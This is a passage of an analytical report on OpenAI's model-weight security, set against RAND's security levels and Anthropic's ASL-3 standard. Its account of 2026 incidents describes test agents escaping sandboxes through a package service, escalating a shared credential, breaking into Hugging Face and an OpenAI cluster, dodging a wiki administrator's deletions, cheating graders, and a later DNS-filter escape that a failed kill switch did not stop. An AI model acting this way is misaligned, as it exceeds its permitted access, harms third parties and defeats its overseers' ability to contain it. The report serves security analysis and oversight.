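The programme's best-known site is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that G42, an Emirati technology company, would build a data centre there and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with the first part due to open in 2026. As described, the arrangement would give OpenAI control of the software, and its approval rule could work much as it does in Texas, but some G42 and Oracle employees would still have physical access to the machines.

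Hosting models abroad adds a risk that approval rules cannot remove. The Emirati government controls the police, the courts and the electricity supply, and could enter the building without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI's best protection is to keep its most dangerous weights out of the country. OpenAI's paper allows for this by acknowledging that some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments" and promising a risk evaluation before the company deploys each new model there. OpenAI also wrote that it was working with the US officials who oversee export controls. They can set conditions on the site because it needs American chips.

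Customers in the Emirates could use the strongest models on servers elsewhere, though the answers would be somewhat slower. OpenAI has not said which of its models, if any, it would refuse to send abroad.

### The hosts' staff

OpenAI has publicly treated its hosts' staff as a danger since its May 2024 post, but it has disclosed less about its current practice. The Frontier Governance Framework covers screening of OpenAI's own "employees and contractors" and mentions access controls and inspections at the sites that host its models. A technician employed by Oracle may be neither. OpenAI's agreements with its hosts may require them to screen and monitor their own staff, but OpenAI has not published those terms or said how many of the hosts' staff could reach its machines.

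In the invented company used earlier to illustrate approval rules, 74 people could each copy the weights on their own. If the company rented servers from three hosts, and 20 engineers at each host could read those servers' memory, the number would rise to 134. The company's own approval rules would not cover the 60 additional people.

Trusted computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip, would remove most of those 60 again if OpenAI kept the server that releases the decryption keys outside the host's control. A large model runs across many chips, so the links between them need encryption too. Technicians would remain a concern because they can open the machine, and chip makers generally offer weaker guarantees against physical tampering than against software attacks.

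OpenAI's security paper for governments lists "hardware-backed security" among the company's protections. The phrase could equally mean trusted computing or the physical keys that staff use to log in.

When an outside company runs a model, the effect depends on who decides which software receives the key to the weights. If OpenAI released the key only to software its own engineers had checked, Microsoft could sell a model's answers without being able to read the weights. Microsoft would have to agree to that, and it has little reason to, since its licence already gives it rights to the weights of the models it sells.

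Trusted computing would help least at Los Alamos. A chip on a closed network cannot get a key from a server in San Francisco, so the key would have to be stored at the laboratory. OpenAI could give it to one of its own cleared employees, who would have to be on site whenever the model was restarted on Venado. If the laboratory's administrators kept the key instead, they could decrypt the weights at any time.

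## What did the July 2026 containment failure show about the published controls?

The AI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Outsiders can use OpenAI's account of the incident to check several of its earlier security claims against what happened. One control it described in 2024 worked as described but was not enough, and another was missing from part of the system.

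### What happened

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran many copies of the models at once as agents, programs that act through tools, each in its own sandbox. It had left out the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The unreleased research model that did most of the damage was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

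The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages. In May agents began leaving notes for one another there, and by the end of the month they had found a way to make it contact other websites for them. Heavy agent activity took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, and the tests restarted on 7 July.

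The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. They targeted Hugging Face because it might host the answers to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July they combined flaws in Hugging Face's systems with login credentials that its users had exposed publicly. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. METR (2026), which investigated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

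From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks, and on 19 July they gained full control of a cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

The test itself is part of the explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up. OpenAI wrote that most already had the correct answer through cheating but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

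### Blocked connections and the way round them

In June 2024 OpenAI described deny-by-default egress as a working control on its research clusters, and the sandboxes seem to have had something similar. On 9 July an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and the network controls blocked it. The controls stopped direct connections but left an indirect route open through Artifactory, which the agent then used.

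OpenAI conceded in its plan of action that denying direct access "proved insufficient" when programs could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led outside by another route. In 2024 OpenAI had presented private links between its clusters and its cloud storage as a way to reduce exposure to the internet. On 20 July 2026 responders deleted the private links between the sandboxes and a web cache, the service through which approved research jobs could read internet content. A private link removes the need for a public route, but its safety depends on what the machine at the other end can reach.

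The restrictions also varied by job. OpenAI meant some jobs to have no internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or software packages. On 26 May, agents using the web cache found credentials that other people had exposed and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but the May incident suggests that an approved route needs monitoring as well as a short list of allowed destinations.

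OpenAI's plan to add intrusion and exfiltration detection to approved connections suggests that at least some of them lacked one or both before.

### One credential for many jobs

OpenAI's 2024 description of least privilege covered both people and the programs they run. OpenAI had designed the sandboxes so that many research jobs shared an Artifactory credential. Agents needed it to download packages, but it also let them write files, and they used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. A read-only credential would have closed that route, although the agents might well have found another.

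A shared credential also makes incidents harder to investigate. If hundreds of jobs log in under one name, the service's records alone cannot show which job did what, so investigators have to reconstruct it from other sources.

On 26 June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator rights. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs when it rebuilt the service in early July, but two days after the rebuild agents were again leaving one another messages, now without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material left over from the earlier break-in, in a part of the service that anyone inside the environment could read, and used it to gain administrator rights again.

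The agents next obtained login tokens for three kinds of system that OpenAI had described in 2024 as protections: the service that stores its secrets, the one that manages identities in its cloud, and the automated pipeline behind the sandboxes. They also set up new internet-facing entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which potentially exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to outside traffic. OpenAI's rule that a second person must approve infrastructure changes did not prevent this, most likely because the agents used the credentials they had taken to make the change directly instead of proposing it as code.

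OpenAI can partly defend its 2024 account, which never claimed that all its research environments had the same controls. The storage that holds model weights may have had much narrower permissions than a service for downloading software. The August plan still implies a general problem, because OpenAI wrote that it had reconfigured its environment to "reduce standing privileges", meaning access that stays in place whether or not anyone is using it.

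### Warnings

In 2024 OpenAI kept its detection controls secret. In its December 2025 cybersecurity post, it gave only a general assurance that its monitoring and response systems ensured that "emerging threats are identified and blocked quickly". In the summer of 2026 the company had at least four chances to recognise what was happening before it did.

| Date | What agents had done by then | What OpenAI did |
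|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team noticed the messages and the disallowed access around this time |
| 27 June | Taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before | Monitoring software raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
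| 17 July | Broken into Hugging Face, which had announced an intrusion the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Taken over a research cluster | Responded to a new alert and began stopping the tests |

That is 54 days from the first observation to the first real attempt to stop the tests, and 22 days from the June alert.

The monitoring software worked on 27 June, and the responders traced its alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They then let the run continue. OpenAI has not published their reasoning, but they may have seen the activity as normal because signs of hacking are expected during a hacking test.

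Under OpenAI's new rule, staff paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the responders needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule is probably the most useful change that came out of the incident, and it requires no new technology.

OpenAI also ran its newer monitors of models' written reasoning over the records of the incident, and concluded that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one, because OpenAI had been refining the monitors using what it learned from the investigation. A page in July would also have helped only if the person who received it had acted differently from the staff on call in June. In October, METR reported that outside researchers had found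 gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing.

### What the red teams missed

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that an outside consultancy and its own red team had tested the research environment. In August 2026 it added that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox the agents escaped from. Both statements can be true, because the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in a service next to the sandbox, which a test of the sandbox alone could miss.

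OpenAI seems to accept this. It promised tests that cover software, supporting services and configuration together, "rather than relying solely on testing individual systems or controls". It also warned that checking a system once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can together create a gap.

A consultancy hired to red-team a system also usually sends only a handful of people for a few weeks. In this incident, roughly 1,200 agents shared their discoveries as they worked, and some had far more reasoning time than any customer gets. No red team in 2024 could have imitated that, so a clean result from one would have been weak evidence that the controls could stop this kind of attacker, though still reasonable evidence that they could stop an ordinary hacker.

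### Could the agents have reached the weights?

OpenAI has not reported that any agent copied model weights, and did not say in its 26 August post whether the agents could have done so. The introduction to the technical report lists customer data, product functionality and availability as unaffected, but does not mention weights.

Some of the disclosed facts are reassuring. A sandbox only carries out the commands that a model issues, and the model and its weights are normally on separate GPU servers. OpenAI described the cluster that the agents took over as supporting virtual machines, so it may not have held any weights.

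The login tokens are the main reason for doubt. An intruder who can use a company's secret store and identity service may reach well beyond the machine they started on. How far depends on each token's permissions and on whether the weight storage required anything beyond a token. Stealing the weights would also have required a connection fast enough to transfer a very large file.

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights after the incident, but this is weak evidence of theft. The model had just attacked two companies, including OpenAI, which was reason enough to isolate it. OpenAI may have changed the encryption keys because it feared the agents had seen the old ones, but new keys are also a normal precaution when moving sensitive files to more restricted storage.

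The incident shows that an attacker got from one sandbox to administrator rights over a cluster, and stayed active inside OpenAI's network for at least six days in July before anyone there moved to stop it. It does not show that OpenAI's weights were within reach, or that the approval rule for them failed, because the agents were looking for test answers. A human intruder with the same access would have had other priorities, and so might a model with different aims.

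### The first pause

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped all ExploitGym runs, initially blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes, and then removed Artifactory from them. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the pause ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing in the meantime, and that the July intrusion had affected four services besides Hugging Face.

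OpenAI set out its new requirements on 18 August. It required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and for software that an attacker could take over while it processes a model's output. It designed the network controls to hold even if one job or supporting service was compromised. The strictest level applied to Astra, which was soon to be rated Critical for cybersecurity, and to all other cyber-related work.

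The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the model, so a job that uses 10,000 GPU-hours would need about 2,000 more. Few companies would use that much extra compute unless they believed the danger was real, but the figure doesn't measure how much the monitors catch.

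OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detection, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection even if both time limits were met. A connection of one gigabit per second can move 450 gigabytes in an hour, a little under half of a one-terabyte file of weights.

### The lapse of 20 September

On 20 September another agent reached the internet while working on a search task in a training run. OpenAI had meant it to use a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of websites, and contacted a public chatbot through that gap.

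The new monitoring detected the containment failure within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the "kill switch" failed.

Since the summer, OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice an escape from weeks to minutes, but it had improved much less at stopping one. If staff were paged when the monitors flagged the run, the August rule should have led them to pause it within about 45 minutes of the escape. The actual delay was long enough to copy a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection, though the agent had only a narrow channel for sending queries, and there is no report that it tried to take anything. The Control Room system would address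 the delay if someone or something gave the instruction to halt.

"Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, according to IANS. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but neither assumption covered whether OpenAI could stop a run after detecting the problem.

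OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. This pause was broader than the summer one, which had applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. That count starts from the lapse, so the wider pause must have been somewhat shorter.

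Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements on 18 August. He concluded that the improvements had been insufficient, which is hard to dispute because the August controls were supposed to hold even if one part failed. He also reported that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered his questions about this, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

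### Training on a stored copy of the web

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in training. It argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those used in other safety-critical industries, an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

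OpenAI described the new training environment on 23 October. Before resuming, it had its own strongest models attack the containment, with tasks such as escaping a sandbox or contacting agents that were supposed to be separate. The models found previously unknown flaws and wrong settings, and in some cases reached outside resources through internal services, the same general weakness as in July. One part of the post is headed "Escaping hardened virtual machines", so the agents evidently had some success against the stronger sandboxes too.

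OpenAI fixed the flaws the attackers had found. According to Radar Digital, the tests found no simple route to the internet that monitoring would miss. That claim is probably fair, but it is modest, because it leaves open the possibility of simple routes that monitoring would catch and complicated ones that it would miss. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws it does not know about, and has made continuous security testing a condition for authorising new training.

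OpenAI now does all reinforcement learning of frontier models offline, with agents searching and browsing web pages it has already stored. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the decision to the series of incidents. The agent that escaped on 20 September had also been using a stored copy of the web, so the protection depends on the isolation around the copy, which OpenAI had by then tested much harder.

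The offline environment resembles OpenAI's May 2024 goal of offline operation, set when the company was mainly concerned with people stealing weights. The 2026 change restricts what a model can reach during training. The data centres keep the connections that engineers need to run and watch experiments, and an intruder seeking the weights could still try to use them. OpenAI has achieved a version of the goal for its models but has not said that it has done so for the files that store their weights.

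OpenAI's 18 November overview included a section on incident response and disclosure. Outsiders had criticised the company's handling of both since July.

### A warning shot or an ordinary security failure?

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In its view, the models had become capable and persistent enough to defeat technical controls together, and other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. It accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded faster to early signals. It also stressed that customers' versions have protections the test versions lacked. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

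Some security specialists saw a more familiar kind of failure. After the September lapse, Rosenquist (2026) argued in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI* that technical brilliance in AI is no substitute for experience in cybersecurity. The record partly supports him. A shared credential, a correct alert that nobody acted on and old key material that any program could read are all ordinary mistakes that good security practice guards against, though it would have helped less against the unknown flaws that the agents discovered. The models got out because of their abilities, but they stayed out for so long more because of OpenAI's own lapses.

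OpenAI's technical report also calls the episode an outlier, the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Later disclosures have made that description less convincing. By late September, Kahn wrote, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's statement that no customer data was affected applied only to the Hugging Face incident, but a reader in August could easily have taken it more broadly.

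Others objected to how OpenAI presented the incident. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency", the release of the attack's details for others to study, and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue spoke for the victim and was asking for something valuable, but many others also wanted the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was ongoing.

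OpenAI did answer much of this criticism. Its technical report came out 36 days after the first disclosure, with a detailed timeline that includes warnings the company missed. Few companies publish this much about a break-in, especially one carried out by their own product. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing broader data than it had to, and said this had made the independent report stronger.

A harder criticism to answer is that outsiders often knew before OpenAI did. Hugging Face found the July intrusion and announced it four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers also traced June posts on a German wiki in which agents discussed getting around their restrictions, and that OpenAI acknowledged the episode afterwards. The wiki's administrator had been deleting the agents'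 pages in alphabetical order, and one agent responded by making a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

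## How do the disclosures compare with RAND's security levels and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard?

OpenAI has described many controls on its model weights but has not said which kinds of attackers they are meant to stop. RAND and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic have both published standards that specify this.

### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND (2024) set out its security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Five of its researchers wrote the report with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular, which tested Astra in 2026. They interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. RAND thanks Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, and Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee two years later. The levels therefore partly reflect what people in the industry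 considered reasonable.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five categories of attacker. It then defined a security level for each category. It generally placed a defense against a particular method of theft at the lowest level whose attackers could use that method.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what RAND adds |
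|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, insiders | Multi-party authorisation, an insider programme, two independent security layers |
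| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output speed, trusted computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A company that reaches a level can still be breached by attackers at that level. RAND wrote that an SL4 system can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading state groups, which can each run more than 100 such operations a year. If the system stopped 95% of them and ten a year targeted the same company, the chance of at least one succeeding within the year would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). RAND defined SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

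### What changes between SL2 and SL5

SL2 is mostly ordinary good security practice, applied thoroughly. RAND stressed keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker may already be an employee, or may have studied the system longer than its developers have. Authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. For example, a researcher might use the software to test a model and receive the scores, but not the weights file. Staff monitor this access manually and with automated alerts. An elite outside team, given access to the system's design and code, attacks the system and also tests what an insider could do.

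RAND's independent layers guard against the failure of any one defence. If an attacker gets through each layer one time in ten, two layers let through one attempt in 100, four let through one in 10,000, and eight let through one in 100 million. This holds only if the layers are independent. If the attacker has a 1% chance of stealing an administrator credential that opens every layer, the risk stays at 1% or more however many layers the company adds.

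At RAND's SL4, a company stops relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections. It uses hardware to limit the speed of outgoing data, and its security team can refuse compromises that other departments want. It also vets its investors and occasionally tests employees' integrity. RAND expected these measures to reduce productivity and convenience much more than those at lower levels.

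SL5 would cut stored weights off from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

### How far away was SL5?

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It thought a company would probably need help from the national security community and that some of the work could take years. The hardest part is protecting a model that has to answer customers over the internet. RAND recommended developing specialised hardware that would hold the weights and let software use them only in limited ways. It left out measures that required novel research, so the remaining work was engineering.

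The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They largely agreed that trusted computing was the best next step, though it was not yet ready for production use.

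RAND's scale is also dated, because its experts estimated what attackers could do in 2024, before AI agents could break into companies on their own. In his summer 2026 post *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote that the July incident gave a glimpse of what a typical attacker will soon be able to do. He added that companies had released downloadable models with hacking abilities only a few months behind the best. A criminal gang with such a model may now manage attacks that RAND's experts thought only states could carry out. A company that adopted every SL3 measure from the 2024 list might therefore no longer be safe from the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

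The 2024 levels also cover only the theft of weights. In a follow-up report, RAND defined five matching levels for "algorithmic insights", its term for what OpenAI calls algorithmic secrets. RAND considered these insights far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A company could protect its weights at SL3 and still lose its methods to someone who reads its staff forum, as someone did at OpenAI in 2023.

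### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, much as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) includes one set of protections against misuse and another against theft. Anthropic activated both on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls aimed primarily at "sophisticated non-state actors". They cover an attack from the first break-in to the removal of the weights. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. The policy at the time also covered state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those who single out Anthropic with new methods.

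The most distinctive control is a limit on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold the weights. For a one-terabyte file to take 30 days to copy, a company would have to cap all outgoing traffic at about three megabits per second, roughly the speed of one video stream. Researchers' legitimate results would have to fit under the same cap, which may be why Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful, while others said they would not work and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

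RAND lists a hardware limit on output speed under SL4, so Anthropic began work early on a type of control that RAND associates with stronger attackers. That work alone doesn't put Anthropic at SL4, which also requires trusted computing, four independent layers of security and many other controls.

### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders the security standard covers. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" on its policy page.

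The change was larger than that description suggests, because the policy defined "sophisticated" employees by their access rather than their skill. The term covered anyone who could reach the systems that process weights, or could ask for temporary access to them, even if they knew little about hacking, and these are the employees best placed to steal a model.

An engineer with approved access could persuade a colleague to authorise her request and then copy the weights. The two-party rule still makes this harder, since she has to deceive or recruit someone, but after the change her success would not mean that Anthropic had failed to meet its standard. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees and other insiders, so ASL-3 is narrower on this point despite having the same number.

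The timing suggests that Anthropic concluded it could not honestly promise protection against these employees by the release date. Publishing a narrower promise is better than quietly missing a broader one, but it also shows that a company can meet a standard by changing it.

### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models the company has deployed. The goals include ambitious research projects on information security, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. On 2 April Anthropic wrote that it had launched these "moonshot" projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

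Version 3.2, from late April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic's summaries of the 2026 versions do not mention insiders, so the May 2025 exclusion is the latest change about them listed on its policy page.

### Control by control

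The RAND column in the table below lists the controls a company at SL3 should have, including those from lower levels. The other two columns show whether each company has said a control is in force, said it is planned, or said neither. Anthropic's planned controls come from a non-binding list it published in October 2024. Anthropic said then that many were already in place, and most of the rest were probably working by the time it activated ASL-3.

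| Control | RAND SL3 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for weight access | Multi-party authorisation | Stated in force: two people | Stated in force: multi-party approval for unreleased weights |
| Limits on outgoing data | Interfaces that hinder copying; a hardware speed limit only at SL4 | Stated in force: preliminary bandwidth limits | Stated in force: blocked by default, with limited interface access. Stated as planned: detection of unusual volumes. Overall speed limit not stated |
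| Weight encryption | In storage and in transit | Not stated in the October 2024 list | Stated in force: in storage and in transit |
| Insider programme | Required | Stated as planned | Stated in force: screening, training, monitoring |
| Named attacker | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders and others | Stated in force: sophisticated non-state attackers, with some insiders excluded | Not stated |
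| Outside audit | Elite outside team with access to design and code | Stated as planned: outside attack teams | Stated in force: general audits and penetration tests. Stated as planned: tests with Cathedral |

OpenAI's disclosures match or exceed Anthropic's in four of the table's six rows, but fall short on limits to outgoing data and on naming the attackers its security is meant to stop. The table compares only what the companies have published, not how well their controls work. Two companies could both report multi-party approval even if approvers at only one of them read every request.

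Some differences don't fit in the table. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have its security team review infrastructure changes, while OpenAI has said only that more than one person must approve them. Anthropic also planned regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance equipment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions inspections only for the sites that host its models. Such sweeps could find a device like the one an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid in a conference room. OpenAI identified the engineer itself, so it may well do sweeps it hasn't written about.

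### What a missing disclosure means

Anthropic's list of planned controls doesn't mention encryption, perhaps because Anthropic considered it too obvious to include. The omission isn't good evidence that Anthropic leaves its weights unencrypted. RAND accepted that developers know a great deal about their own security that they cannot responsibly share. OpenAI's list is non-exhaustive, so it may also omit controls that are in place.

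A company's silence about a security control is weaker evidence that it lacks the control if it would be unlikely to mention the control anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has a certain control, and that companies with the control mention it 60% of the time. If the company says nothing, the chance that it has the control falls to about 29%. If companies with the control mention it only 10% of the time, perhaps because secrecy makes it work better, the chance falls only to about 47%.

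OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would keep its detection systems secret, so its silence about them is almost uninformative. Its silence about an overall bandwidth limit is somewhat more informative, because Anthropic had publicised its own limits a year before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI could have announced a limit without revealing the exact speed. Knowing that a limit exists helps a thief very little and may discourage some thieves.

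A security trap can work even when its existence is public. Anthropic's 2024 list included honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them, and Anthropic said these would include fake model weights. A thief who reads this can't be sure which files are real. RAND lists honeypots at SL3. OpenAI's list of controls does not mention them, though the company may use them.

### Why name an attacker?

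If a company names the attacker its security is meant to stop, a test can disprove its claim. For example, a company that says its weights are safe from an ordinary employee can hire a team, give them an ordinary employee's account and a month to work, and see whether they reach the files. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify an attacker, so the company could dismiss a successful attack by saying the testers were unrealistically capable, or cite a failed attack as evidence of security even if the testers were unskilled.

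If a criminal gang stole Claude's weights, Anthropic would have broken its ASL-3 commitment, but not if the thief were a foreign intelligence service that had targeted the company. If either stole OpenAI's weights, readers could not tell from OpenAI's published wording whether the company had broken a promise.

OpenAI has described its attackers in general terms. In May 2024 it wrote that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" pursue AI technology and that it defends against them every day. That sounds like states, but defending against them doesn't mean OpenAI expects to stop them. In December 2025 OpenAI described expert teams that would test its safeguards against misuse, not its protection against theft, by trying to get past its defences like a "determined and well-resourced adversary".

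When a company names the attackers it aims to stop, outsiders can also notice more easily if it later lowers that aim. Critics can object to Anthropic's insider exclusion because the company had written down which insiders it covered. OpenAI has published no such list, so it could make a similar change without the public seeing it.

### Where OpenAI might fall on RAND's scale

OpenAI does not claim a RAND level in its Frontier Governance Framework, nor does Brockman in his post. The published evidence is too limited for an outsider to assign one, but it allows a few comparisons with individual SL2 and SL3 measures.

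OpenAI has described some SL3 measures, including multi-party approval and limits on how fast users can query unreleased models. It is less clear whether OpenAI meets RAND's interface rule, which allows authorised staff to work with the weights only through a protective interface. OpenAI wrote that it restricts interface access to authorised personnel, but did not say that all access to the weights goes through the interface. In 2024, its AccessManager tool could grant staff access to the storage itself.

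OpenAI's handling of weight copies is a more serious concern because RAND expects companies to control them by SL2. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI took up to six days longer to find one checkpoint of the quarantined model family than to find the others. If every copy had been on a few closely monitored systems from the start, OpenAI would probably have found them all at once. RAND warned that a less secure copy can undo otherwise thorough protection. One lapse under pressure doesn't prove that OpenAI falls short of SL2, especially since RAND allows companies to reach the same goals by other means.

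The incident also raises doubts about whether OpenAI's security layers were independent. After taking over a single package service, the agents got login tokens for three separate protective systems, which probably shared a weakness. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI was "designing systems that require multiple independent controls to fail simultaneously" before a catastrophe could occur. This is close to RAND's idea of layers, but he was describing work in progress.

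RAND predicted that stronger security would reduce speed and convenience. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new standards for training and testing environments, meant to contain its models, had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Isolating these environments can also hinder human thieves who get into them, but it does less to stop an employee with approved access to stored weights.

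### Outside assessments

In AI Lab Watch's April 2025 review of the Preparedness Framework, Stein-Perlman did not grade OpenAI's security, writing that it was "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". This is sensible, since readers of the framework can judge what OpenAI has promised but not how well its controls work.

He also described what would have let him go further. He wanted OpenAI to publish the results of penetration tests, or at least to state that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. He wanted a record of past security incidents and a statement of which attackers OpenAI did and did not plan to withstand, an idea he took from Anthropic's policy. He hoped for a plan that would allow OpenAI to reach SL5, and for stronger rules, such as making it very hard even for staff to download weights.

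OpenAI has since partly met the request for incident reports with its detailed account of the July 2026 break-in. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published 13 months after the review, still doesn't meet the request for named attackers. Stein-Perlman considered other companies' safety frameworks inadequate too.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research used a much stronger method in their three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, reported in October 2026, because they had access inside the company. They looked for ways an AI agent could avoid the monitors and found several. The findings are good evidence about the monitoring, but a human thief would face different controls, including the approval rule for weights. Rating OpenAI against SL3 would take a similar test in which the team tried to steal a model, first from outside and then with an employee's account.

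### What OpenAI wants governments to require

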